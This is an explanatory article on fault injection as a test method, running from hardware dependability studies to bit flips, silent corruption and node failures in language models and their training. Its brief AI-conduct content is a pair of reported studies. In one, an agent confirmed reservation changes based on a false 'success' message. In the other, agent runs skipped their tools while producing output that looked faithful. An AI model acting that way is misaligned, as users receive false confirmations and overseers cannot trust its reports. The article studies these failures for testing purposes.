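# Fault injection as a test method for AI systems

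## Fault injection before machine learning, and the five layers of an AI system

Fault injection is a test method in which engineers break part of a system on purpose and measure what happens. Chip designers have forced wrong voltages onto processor pins, programmers have added bugs to source code, and operators of large websites have switched off their own servers during the working day. They do this for much the same reason, which is to test safeguards at a time when someone is watching. Backup systems, error checks and recovery routines do nothing visible until something goes wrong, and serious faults are so rare that a team could otherwise wait years to learn whether its safeguards work.

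Researchers now apply fault injection to artificial intelligence, most recently to agents, which are language models that work toward a goal in several steps by calling software tools and reading the results. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents at a simulated airline's service desk. When a customer asks to change a reservation, the agent calls a tool that updates the airline's records. The researchers suppressed the update but let the tool return its usual message, "status: success". Looking up the reservation again would have exposed the problem, but in 101 of 141 such runs the agent relied on the false report.

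Most tests of agents don't cover this situation. According to *AgentCheck* (2026), the standard benchmarks measure whether an agent completes a task when its tools work correctly, so a high score is evidence of little more than competence under ideal conditions.

### Fault, error and failure

The vocabulary of fault injection comes from dependability engineering, the study of computer systems that people have to rely on. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that everyday speech blurs. A *failure* is an externally visible event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, worded this way because someone has to decide how far back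 to trace the causes.

A fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure, but neither step is certain. A bug in a line of code that never runs stays dormant. If some input reaches that line, the fault becomes active and produces an error. The error may still do no harm, because the program may overwrite the bad value, never need it, or override it with a second copy. The number of faults in a system is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail. Much of fault injection tries to measure how often faults lead to failures.

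These chains can also connect, because when one component fails, the component that depends on it receives that failure as an external fault. In the airline test, the booking tool fails by reporting a change that it did not make, and this failure is a fault for the agent. The error is the false entry in the text the agent works from, and the failure occurs when the customer reads a confirmation of a change that does not exist. Whether an event is called a failure or a fault depends on where the system boundary is drawn, so anyone who reports a fault-injection result has to state where the system under test begins and ends.

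### The parts of an experiment

*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes an injection experiment by four sets, abbreviated FARM. F is the set of faults. A is the activation, the workload that exercises the system so that the faults can have an effect. R is the set of readouts, the observations that the experimenters record. M is the set of measures that they compute from the other three. A test's *fault model* states which faults it injects, where, how often and for how long.

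The team's own test case was Delta-4, a European design for a fault-tolerant network of computers. The prototype had four nodes, each with a host computer and a network controller. For F, the team forced up to three pins at a time to a constant zero or one, across 86 chips on one node's controller board. Most of these faults were intermittent, and the others were transient or permanent. For A, the team sent two types of message traffic between the nodes. For R, it recorded whether the fault had produced an error, whether the controller's self-checks had detected it and taken the node off the network, and whether the remaining nodes went on communicating correctly. The team ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly seventy days of machine time.

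Sensors on the injection devices showed that 93% of the experiments had produced an error. The other 7% could not show how the safeguards handle errors, because no error reached them, and counting them as successes would have overstated how well the machine handles errors. Similarly, if an AI agent never calls the broken tool during a test, that run should not count as a pass.

The central measure in M was *coverage*, the probability that the safeguards cope with a fault, given that one has occurred. It is estimated by dividing the number of experiments in which the system coped by the number that count as significant. Delta-4's coverage was 85.02% with a controller that had only limited self-checking, and a later release of the communication software raised it to 90.32%. A redesigned controller with duplicated hardware, running a still newer release, reached 99.55%, with 18 faults not tolerated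 in 4,019 significant experiments (the 95% confidence interval ran from 99.34% to 99.70%). The increase from 90.32% to 99.55% reduced the proportion of faults not tolerated by a factor of about twenty. Some faults in one node also knocked healthy nodes off the network, and the team had to add separate terms for this to its mathematical model.

Coverage is the conditional probability that a system handles a fault, given that one has occurred. If faults occur at a rate λ and the safeguards handle a share C of them, unhandled faults occur at a rate of about λ(1 − C). At one fault a year, a coverage of 90.32% lets one through about every ten years, and a coverage of 99.55% lets one through about every 220 years. Fault injection can estimate C but not λ, because the experimenter decides how many faults to inject. An estimate of λ has to come from records of real operation or from a guess.

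### From seeded bugs to switched-off servers

The earliest form of fault injection in software was a way to estimate how many bugs a program contained. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding errors in programs to train programmers and keep them alert, much as air-defence crews saw artificial aircraft on their radar screens during long, empty shifts. Harlan Mills of IBM saw that planted bugs could also be used to estimate how many real ones remained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a January 1977 report for the US Air Force from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credits Mills with the suggestion and traces the calculation to wildlife biologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch.

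Suppose a team hides 100 known bugs in a program and hands it to a tester who does not know where they are. The tester finds 120 bugs. Of these, 80 turn out to be planted and 40 are real. The tester has caught 80% of the planted bugs, and if the same holds for the real ones, then 40 is 80% of the total: about 50 real bugs existed and 10 remain. In the report's notation, with *t* seeded bugs, *s* bugs found and *c* bugs that are both, the estimate of all bugs in the program is

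N = s × t / c = 120 × 100 / 80 = 150,

and subtracting the 100 seeded bugs leaves 50.

The estimate is subject to chance. If every bug is equally easy to find, the 120 bugs the tester finds are a random sample of the 150 in the program, 100 of which are seeded. The expected number of seeded bugs in the sample is 80, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Finding 75 or 85 seeded bugs, roughly two standard deviations off, would have put the estimated number of remaining bugs at 15 or 6. Estimates from small tests are much less precise. In the report's own example, a program has 100 errors, of which 20 are tagged, and a second person finds 25. An overlap of 4, 5 or 6 then gives an estimate of 125, 100 or 83, with no possible values in between.

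The larger problem is the formula's assumption that seeded and real bugs are equally easy to find. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* notes that this "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland", since anybody can find some errors at once while others go undiscovered for years. If the planted bugs are easier to find than the real ones, the estimate is too low. Suppose a tester catches 80% of the planted bugs but only half of the real ones. If the tester has found 40 real bugs, another 40 remain, but the formula estimates 10. The estimate can also be too high. In the version where two people debug the same program independently, different search habits reduce the overlap between their lists and inflate the estimate. The report proposes sorting errors into classes of difficulty, which helps only if someone can assign each error to the right class. Every later study that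 draws a conclusion about real faults from artificial ones makes some version of the same assumption, usually without a formula that makes it explicit.

Hardware engineers in the 1980s and 1990s wanted to test the spare processors and checking circuits in their machines. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed injecting physical faults into a working prototype. Their laboratory in Toulouse built a tool called Messaline to do this, and used it on a computerized railway control system and on Delta-4. By 1997, Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer were able to survey a range of such tools in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*. Some made contact with the circuit, through probes on the pins or a socket between the chip and its board. Others injected faults without contact. At Chalmers University in Sweden, researchers put a small two-processor computer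 in a vacuum chamber and exposed one processor to heavy-ion radiation, using the other as a reference to detect flipped bits.

The most instructive result in that survey comes from Vienna, where researchers subjected one system, MARS, to pin-level injection, radiation and electromagnetic interference in turn. The three methods produced different types of errors, so surviving one did not show that the system would survive the others. Pin-level injection was better at exercising the detection mechanisms outside the processor, while radiation and interference exercised the software checks more.

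Software injection was cheaper. Rather than irradiate a chip, testers use a program to change the contents of memory or a register to what a damaged chip might have left there. In *Fault injection experiments using FIAT* (1990), Barton, Czeck and colleagues used an automated system to inject three fault types exhaustively into various locations and monitor how the target behaved. Such tools can alter a program's code before it runs, or inject faults while it runs, when a timer expires or the program reaches a chosen instruction. Hsueh and colleagues note that software cannot reach every part of a chip, that the injecting code may disturb the workload it is supposed to test, and that its timing is too coarse to catch very short-lived effects. They also describe experiments with a tool called Ferrari on Sun workstations, in which many faults in input/output routines and system libraries went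 undetected because the workload seldom used those routines. The choice of workload (A) can therefore determine a result as much as the choice of faults (F).

Around 2010 the method left the laboratory. Netflix was moving its video service to rented machines in Amazon's cloud, where any single server might vanish without warning. Its engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shut down randomly chosen servers in the live service, during working hours, so that people were at their desks to deal with the consequences. Out of this grew *chaos engineering*, which is fault injection into running services to test a stated hypothesis about their normal behaviour. An experiment has four steps:

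1. Define the steady state, a measurable output that indicates normal service. Netflix used the number of videos that customers start per second.
2. State the hypothesis that this number will hold up when a particular fault strikes.
3. Inject the fault, for instance a crashed server or a slow connection, for a limited share of the traffic, and leave a comparable share alone as a control.
4. Analyse the difference between the two groups. If the number drops only in the group with the fault, the hypothesis was wrong and the engineers have found a weakness.

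In the Delta-4 tests, the Toulouse team checked its machine against written properties, such as whether messages arrived in the right order, whereas Netflix compared its service with the same service on an ordinary day. Netflix's standard is looser, but it does not require a complete specification, which is a considerable advantage for AI systems.

### Five layers

A deployed AI system includes much more than a model. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and sorted them into six technical layers, from the service that users see down to the machines. A simpler division by the location of the fault is enough for comparing experiments across the field, provided it also includes the people involved.

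| Layer | Where the fault sits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stored or incoming data, including training labels and retrieved documents | Some photographs of cats in a training set carry the label "dog" |
| Model | The architecture, training code, settings or deployed version of a model | An operator swaps the model behind a document search for another version, and the old index no longer fits |
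| Infrastructure | The chips, memory, network or machines that run the model | One bit flips in a memory cell that holds a model weight |
| Integration | The boundary between components | The booking tool reports a change that it did not make |
| Human-in-the-loop | A person who uses, supervises or gives feedback to the system | A supervisor approves an agent's request without reading it |

A fault belongs to the layer where it originates, even if its effects appear in another. A flipped bit in a memory chip may change a weight and cause the model to give wrong answers, but the fault is still in the chip. Some cases are harder to place and need explicit rules. For example, a false document that arrives through a search tool could count as a data fault or an integration fault.

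A single test can span several layers. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) injected 23 faults into a system of six components that routes a question, searches for documents, ranks them, generates an answer, calls tools and coordinates the rest. One fault silently swapped the model that turns documents into searchable vectors. Another added delay 200 milliseconds at a time, and a third damaged the precision of numbers in the messages between components. Each scenario ran 100 times with and 100 times without each candidate safeguard. The study measured how many components the failure reached, how long it took to detect, what share of simultaneous requests it affected and how long recovery took. Arlat's team would have recognised this plan, though perhaps not the difficulty of deciding whether the final answer was right.

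### Why learned systems strain the method

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies, considers what it would take to certify machine learning for aircraft, cars and trains. It identifies two basic differences from classical software. Learning algorithms are fundamentally stochastic, while classical solutions are essentially deterministic, and data rather than instructions determine how a learned component behaves. Nobody wrote down the rule a network uses to tell a cat from a dog, so there is no line of code to inspect and often no specification to test against.

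Some tasks still have an exact answer. In the airline example, the flight is either changed or not. But a request to summarize a contract has many acceptable answers, and no list of them exists in advance. Without an exact definition of "correct", deciding when the service has departed from correct service is a matter of judgement. This problem is common with language models. Dependability engineers knew it in a milder form, and Avižienis and colleagues already allow that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

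Learned systems also give some wrong answers when no fault is present. An image classifier with 95% accuracy mislabels one picture in twenty on a healthy machine. (Machine-learning theory often uses "error" for this difference between the output and the correct answer, but here the word means an incorrect internal state.) A wrong answer after an injection therefore proves little unless the experimenter knows how the system behaves without the fault. He and colleagues injected a fault into a task only if the same agent configuration had first solved the task without one. This check is imperfect when a model may answer differently on a second attempt, so repeated runs matter more here than they did for Delta-4.

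Fluent output can also make faults in a language model harder to notice. The Delta-4 controllers had a fail-silent design, in which a broken node was supposed to withdraw from the network so that the other nodes could detect the failure from its silence. A language model that receives a damaged document or an empty search result usually keeps writing good sentences. The older literature uses *silent failure* for the absence of any output, whereas work on AI uses *silent fault* for a fault that produces a well-formed but wrong result and raises no alarm.

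*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) planted 50 silent failures in tests of an agent that extracts values from technical datasheets. In 25 of them, the run bypassed its tools. A score based only on the fidelity of the output flagged none of the 50, while a detector that looked for the tool calls themselves flagged all of them. The researchers note that this detector misses a run that makes every expected call but on the wrong document.

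### Faults and attacks

Deliberately feeding a system false data looks a lot like hacking it, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious fault from outside. Yu and colleagues count external attacks among the faults that injection tools can simulate, including adversarial attacks, which alter an image or a text just enough to make a model go wrong. An accident and an attack can also involve the same physical event. A cosmic ray can corrupt a memory chip, and so can an intruder who warms the chip with a hairdryer, an example from the 2004 taxonomy.

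Faults caused by nature, wear or carelessness occur without anyone studying the system first, while an attacker looks for the one fault that works and uses it again. A tester who wants to know how a system copes with accidental faults should sample them in roughly their natural proportions, as Arlat and colleagues recommended in 1993, and can then report a rate. Delta-4's best configuration tolerated 99.55% of the injected faults that took effect, which is an excellent result for accidental faults. The figure would mean very little against an intelligent attacker with access to the pins, who would pick one of the 18 faults that got through.

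The confusion can also cause harm in the other direction. A successful attack proves that a bad input exists, but not how often ordinary operation will produce one. A model that fails on a carefully altered photograph may work well with rain on the lens. The two kinds of test still often lead to the same repair, because an outside fault usually needs a weakness inside the system before it can do harm. For example, an agent that reads the reservation back before confirming it has some protection whether the false "success" came from a bug or an intruder.

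## Infrastructure faults from bit flips to lost machines, 2017 to 2026

Neural networks have long had a reputation for tolerating hardware errors. Each output is a sum over hundreds or thousands of products, so a small error in one product tends to have little effect on the total, and engineers can often round a network's numbers to eight bits with little loss of accuracy. Unlike rounding, which changes every number slightly, a hardware fault can change a single number by a factor of 10^38 and leave almost all the others intact.

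Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, tested neural networks' reputation for tolerating hardware faults on simulated accelerators, the specialised chips that run such networks. They flipped one bit per run in four image classifiers, 3,000 times for each storage element in the arithmetic units, and counted how often the top-ranked label changed. In a classifier called AlexNet, the label changed in 0.38% of cases with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and in 7.19% with a 32-bit fixed-point format whose range far exceeded what the network needed. A 32-bit fixed-point format with a narrower range cut the latter share by a factor of about 240. The classifier tolerated most bit flips, but a poorly chosen number format made it much more vulnerable.

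Li and colleagues call a changed label a *silent data corruption* (SDC), meaning a wrong result that no hardware or software check reports. Later studies apply the term to any changed word of output, or to any wrong number inside the computation, so the studies' SDC rates are not directly comparable.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

A high-energy particle or an unstable voltage can flip a stored bit without damaging the chip. Engineers call this a *soft error*, although in dependability terminology it is a transient fault. Its effect depends on which bit flips.

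A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *E*, and 23 fraction bits that form a whole number *F*. Its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F / 2^23).

A weight of 0.5 has sign s = 0, exponent E = 126 (01111110 in binary) and fraction F = 0. Flipping the top exponent bit raises E to 254 (11111110), and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. The second-highest exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it lowers E to 62 and shrinks the weight to about 3 × 10^−20, which is effectively zero. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8.

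A network with millions of weights usually still works if one is lost, but a weight of 10^38 swamps the values it is combined with. Every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit increases the number's magnitude or, if the magnitude is already 1 or more, produces infinity or "not a number" (NaN). The values in trained networks cluster around zero. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change a label, and that flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0.

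The same arithmetic explains why formats differ. Language models commonly use either 16-bit formats or small integers that a scale factor converts back to real numbers. Among the 16-bit formats, float16 has five exponent bits and bfloat16 has eight.

| Format | Exponent bits | 0.5 after the worst flip | Change from the mildest flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.00000006 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.004 |
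| float16 | 5 | 32,768 | 0.0005 |
| 8-bit integer scaled to cover −1 to 1 | none | −0.5 | 0.008 |

### How an error fades or spreads inside a network

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose a fault changes a float16 weight from 0.5 to 32,768. If the input to that weight is 0, the product is still 0 and the fault has no effect. Zeros are common in many networks because ReLU, a popular activation function, replaces negative values with zero.

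If the input is −0.2, the product is about −6,554 instead of −0.1. The sum becomes strongly negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so only a small error remains. If the input is 0.2, the product is about +6,554 and passes through ReLU unchanged. Many image classifiers follow ReLU with max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Pooling therefore discards corrupted values that are too small but not those that are too large.

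Normalisation limits the damage in a different way. Language models often use a form that takes all *n* values at some point in the network, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If one corrupted value M is far larger than the rest, the mean is about M/n and the standard deviation about M/√n, so the corrupted value comes out at about √n however large M was. With n = 4,096, the value 6,554 shrinks to about 64. But the corrupted value also raises the standard deviation to about 102. If the standard deviation would otherwise have been about 1, the other 4,095 values come out about a hundred times too small.

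Li and colleagues found that pooling or ReLU masked an average of 84% of the faults in AlexNet with float16 numbers before they reached the last layer. AlexNet and a close relative normalise values after each of their first two layers, and bit flips in those layers rarely changed the predicted label. Two networks without normalisation had no layers with similar protection.

A chip holds so many bits that it can be unsafe even if each flip is unlikely to cause harm. The team estimated failure rates for Eyeriss, an accelerator that keeps data in small buffers and reuses it many times, so one flipped bit can enter many calculations. Without protection, its failure rate could be orders of magnitude above the limit of ten failures per billion hours for the whole chip, which the team took from the road-vehicle safety standard. In selected networks and formats, a software check for values outside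 a layer's normal range caught 92% of the harmful errors, and about 98% of its alarms were correct.

### TensorFI and the computation graph

That study used a simulator adapted to particular networks. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) presented a tool for almost any model written in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. TensorFlow represents a model as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation, such as addition, and each connection carries a result to the next operation.

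TensorFlow does not allow changes to a finished graph, so TensorFI builds a copy beside it. Each operation in the copy does the same computation as the original but can also corrupt the result. Suppose a graph adds 2 and 3 and multiplies the sum by 4. The original outputs 20. If TensorFI flips the lowest exponent bit of the sum in the copy, 5 becomes 2.5 and the copy outputs 10. The tester then compares the two outputs. No data flows from the copy back to the original. The programmer has to change only one line of code.

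The tool could flip a bit in one element or in all elements of a result, substitute random values, or set everything to zero. A tester could choose one fault per run, one fault in each type of operation, or a fixed probability of a fault in every operation. Chen and colleagues injected 1,000 random faults for each combination of 14 configurations and ten inputs, a total of 140,000 per model.

Their results depended heavily on the fault model. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, gave a wrong answer in under 1% of runs with a single bit flip. When the team injected a fault into every type of operation, the share rose to about 38%. Random replacement values did less harm than bit flips, probably because they were closer to the correct values. The effect also depended on which operation was faulty. In one image classifier, almost every fault in the operation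 that picks the highest-scoring label produced a wrong answer, while faults in matrix multiplications seldom did.

TensorFI had two limits that later work addressed. It corrupted only the results of operations, so it could not reproduce a fault that makes a program crash. It also covered only inference, the use of a finished model, on the grounds that training usually happens once and developers can check the trained model afterwards. That reasoning was sensible for a classifier of handwritten digits but is much less convincing for a language model whose training occupies thousands of chips for months.

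### Bit flips in language models

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Most of them are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block combines *attention*, which draws information from earlier tokens, with further layers of ordinary units. *GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) describes an early fault injection tool for transformers that can corrupt weights, intermediate values and parts of the attention mechanism.

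The first experiments with it were small. Howard flipped fraction bits in ten layers of GPT-2, an older model with 117 million parameters, and measured how well it predicted 100 short lines of text. Predictions became significantly worse, in the statistical sense, for only one layer, which may be chance since ten were tested. The result fits the arithmetic above, since flips in the fraction bits have mild effects. A second experiment added random noise to the weights of a film review classifier. Accuracy fell at every injection site, but the test used only 50 reviews.

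In a much larger study that worked closer to the hardware, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in registers while a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for AI work, executed individual instructions. They tested six models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. On average, a single flip crashed the program or changed its output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. The flips seem to have acted almost independently, because eight independent flips with a 21.7% chance each would cause a crash or changed output in 1 − 0.783^8, or 86%, of runs.

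Many of the visible effects were crashes. GPUs use whole-number instructions to calculate memory addresses, and a wrong address often stops the program, which alerts the operator to the fault. Silent changes came mainly from floating-point numbers, especially from flips of the top exponent bit. Those flips silently changed the output in about 24% of runs for the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, compared with under 1% for flips in low-order bits. In one case that the team traced instruction by instruction, a value of about 0.2 had become 6.8 × 10^37, which matches what flipping the top exponent bit produces.

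Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three models with between 3.8 and 8.5 billion parameters and measured the effect on answer quality over 13 sets of test questions. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about four percentage points on multiple-choice reasoning questions and five on programming and mathematics. These averages combine many harmless flips with a few very damaging ones. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.0% without faults. It scored 62.8% with flips in the top exponent bit of a float16 number and at least 80% with flips in any other position.

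Among number formats, scaled integers recovered best, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. The exponent lengths in the table of formats explain most of this order, but float32 and bfloat16 have equally long exponents. Bfloat16 probably did worse than float32 because it has half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the exponent.

The evidence on which layers are most vulnerable is less consistent. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy was stable when they injected faults into early and middle blocks, but fell when they injected them into the last three or four. Later blocks can correct an early error, but few blocks remain to correct a late one. Within a block, layers that compress many values into few were the most vulnerable. But Chai and colleagues found that the first layer of one Llama model was by far its most vulnerable, and that other models had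 weak layers in the middle. The two teams injected faults differently, and Chai's team counted any changed token as a corruption, even if the answer was still right. Neither set of results supports a general rule about depth, but both support extra protection near the output. Chai's team also found that the final component, which turns internal values into a choice of token, was the most vulnerable of the four they compared.

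Whether long outputs amplify an error depends on how long the fault lasts and which token it affects. A transient arithmetic fault disturbs the calculation of one token. If the model still picks the same token, the rest of the text usually continues as before, but if it picks a different one, every later token builds on the mistake. A bit flip in a weight persists for the whole answer. On a set of programming tasks, Huang and colleagues recorded an average accuracy of 42.4% without faults, 40.2% after arithmetic faults while the model was processing the question, and 38.2% after weight faults at the same stage.

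Faults early in an answer usually did more harm than later ones. In one mathematics problem, the team injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. Nearly all answers stayed correct at most positions, but accuracy fell by up to 10% at two of them. The researchers think such positions hold the numbers that the rest of the calculation depends on. In these tests, amplification was a risk at particular tokens rather than a steady growth of error with length. However, the outputs were fairly short (up to 512 tokens for one set of programming tasks). Models that reason over many thousands of tokens have more chances to make mistakes and to correct them.

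Some designs have spare capacity that hides faults. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its weights for each token, and the one Huang's team tested used 20 to 30% of its expert modules on the test questions. It was less sensitive to weight faults than the standard version because many bit flips landed in idle modules. The small component that selects the experts was highly sensitive, but it holds under 0.1% of the weights.

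The first token of an answer needs extra protection because in a multiple-choice test it is often the whole answer. Huang's team generated it twice and compared the results, which detected 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by 3.4%. Checking a matrix multiplication takes less computation than repeating it. If Y = A × W, the column sums of A, multiplied by W, must equal the column sums of Y. The team estimated that checking only the most vulnerable layers, which account for about a third of the matrix work, would avoid 80 to 90% of the lost accuracy.

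Most of these studies assume a brief fault in the arithmetic. *ReaLM* (2025) gives the usual justification, that permanent faults are fairly easy to detect and that error-correcting codes (ECC), which store extra check bits, handle memory faults. Huang and colleagues object that not every GPU or on-chip store has full ECC, and that some codes correct only single flips. Two flips in the same weight lowered Phi's average accuracy to 61.9%, compared with 64.0% for one. Neither assumption covers chips with hidden defects that cause errors only now and then, which have turned out to matter in data centres.

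### Silent corruption during training

A transient fault during inference may spoil one answer. During training, a wrong number can have lasting consequences because each step starts from the weights the previous step adjusted.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real rather than simulated faults in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption, and paired each with a healthy one. The two servers in each pair trained the same model on the same data, with software that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy servers produced identical results under this setup, so any difference within a pair had to come from the defect.

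In the first experiment, the team compared results after each part of the calculation and overwrote the faulty ones to stop errors from building up. Twelve of the 15 servers produced wrong values. On the worst server, almost 3% of the values in one part of the attention calculation were wrong, compared with about four in a billion on another server. The errors came in bursts separated by long quiet periods, a pattern that a single randomly timed bit flip does not imitate well.

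The second experiment let errors accumulate within a training step and then restored the correct weights. It measured the error in the *gradient*, the set of numbers used to adjust each weight. This error was at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient at any step on any server. The third experiment let errors accumulate without correction. The training loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts its training data, stayed close to that of the healthy server, but the weights drifted away from the healthy server's weights, which an engineer watching only the loss would have missed. When the team adapted already trained models to new tasks, most of the faulty servers gave normal results, but some produced sudden jumps in the loss, which in some cases ruined the model.

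Deliberate injection has reproduced much of this pattern. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) observed spreading NaN values, short jumps in the loss and lasting drift in the weights. Their safeguard repeats the latest training step when it detects signs of a harmful update. It worked in models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating the step suits intermittent faults, because a permanent defect could produce the same wrong result again.

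The effect of a fault also depends on where it occurs. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, from the backward pass, which calculates the gradient. In the forward pass, lasting damage came from faults in the queries and keys, the values that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. In the backward pass, location mattered little, and the harm depended largely on the exponents of the gradient values. The team therefore recalculates only the query and key path and uses less computationally demanding safeguards elsewhere, which adds 1.65 to 6.76% to the running time. The two test models had about a billion parameters or fewer, so the overhead at full scale is still uncertain.

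Reports from very large training runs suggest that silent corruption occurs regularly but not constantly. Ma and colleagues cite six interruptions that Meta attributed to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and a Google estimate of one event every week or two during the training of Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, in which silent corruption and other numerical problems caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but an investigation could take from hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

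### Lost machines and stalled networks

Those 37 interruptions were 5.5% of the total in that training job. Faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 22.9%, devices on the servers' internal connections 18.0%, and communication timeouts 9.0%. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At eight GPUs per server, that is one every 2.6 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours for 16,000 GPUs.

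In synchronous training, losing one machine can stop all the others, because each GPU works on its own share of the data and all of them must combine their gradients before any can start the next step. The standard protection is a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights and other training state. After a failure, the operators replace the broken machine and restart every machine from the last checkpoint.

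Frequent checkpoints take time, and rare ones put more work at risk. If saving takes δ seconds, the interval between checkpoints is T, and failures come every M seconds on average, the share of time lost is roughly

δ/T + T/(2M),

because a failure destroys half an interval of work on average. The loss is smallest when T = √(2δM). With δ = 2.5 seconds and M = 2.78 hours, the best interval is just under four minutes and the loss is about 2.2%. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives nearly the same result for Llama 3.1, with a checkpoint every four minutes and a loss of about 2.1%. That is a model's estimate and not a measurement. The job on 32,000 GPUs lost between 3 and 5% of its time.

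The formula leaves out restart time, which grows with the cluster. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger size took up to ten minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, so ten-minute restarts would leave eight minutes of useful work out of every 18, or 44%.

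The 18-minute figure deserves some caution, because scaling the failure rate at 32,000 GPUs in proportion to cluster size gives a failure every 50 minutes. Either each machine fails more often in larger clusters or the two figures count different things. With 50 minutes between failures, the ordinary method would still spend about 80% of its time on useful work.

Meta's alternative divides the cluster into replicas, each with a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica stops and the others keep training. The team tested this on 98,000 GPUs in 12 replicas by killing one replica. Training stalled for about three minutes when the replica stopped and for about another 100 seconds when it came back. About 90 seconds of the first delay was avoidable, half of it caused by software that smooths the cluster's power consumption and half by a bug. Neither problem would have appeared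 in a run without failures.

From this single test, the team calculates a useful time of 80%. The calculation assumes a total stall of three minutes, then seven minutes with 11 of 12 replicas and eight minutes at full strength: (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%. But the stalls in the test added up to nearly five minutes, which would give about 72%. The 80% figure depends on repairs that the team had not yet tested at full scale. In smaller experiments with 256 GPUs, repeatedly removing replicas made no visible difference to the quality of the finished model.

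PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes a harsher test, using torchft, a tool built on a similar principle. A model with one billion parameters trained on 300 GPUs in 30 groups while a script cancelled one group's job every 60 seconds, about 1,100 times in 19 hours. The training program discards any step that a failure interrupts, and it completed 5,145 of 6,249 steps. With almost all groups present at any time, overall efficiency was 81.2%.

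In a second run, failures came at random, every 15 seconds on average. The model still kept learning, although only 30.2% of steps succeeded and an average of 63% of the groups were working. Multiplying those two figures gives 19%, and the increase in step time from 10.9 to 15.5 seconds lowers this to the published efficiency of 13.4%.

| Training run | GPUs | Time between failures | Useful training time | Basis |
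|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta production job (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% | Recorded |
| Meta, full restart after each failure | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% | Calculated |
| Meta, replicas | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% | Calculated from one deliberate failure |
| torchft, regular failures (PyTorch) | 300 | 60 seconds | 81.2% | Measured under injection |
| torchft, random failures | 300 | 15 seconds | 13.4% | Measured under injection |

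Such extreme failure rates let the developers exercise the recovery code more than a thousand times in a day, including when a group failed while still starting up, but they do not predict the efficiency of a normal run. The developers had switched off checkpoints, so a returning group had to copy its weights from a healthy one. They exempted one of the 30 groups from injected failures to keep a continuous log, so at least one healthy copy was almost certain to exist. Cancelling a job is a clean way to fail, since the whole group stops at once.

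A stalled network is harder to diagnose because when one GPU stops responding without crashing, all the others wait for it and the symptom appears everywhere. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that traces which GPUs are waiting for which until it finds the one holding up the rest. To test it, they injected about 1,500 faults that made training jobs hang. Unlike in real incidents, they knew the cause of each hang and could check the tool's diagnosis against it. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list of candidates in the others.

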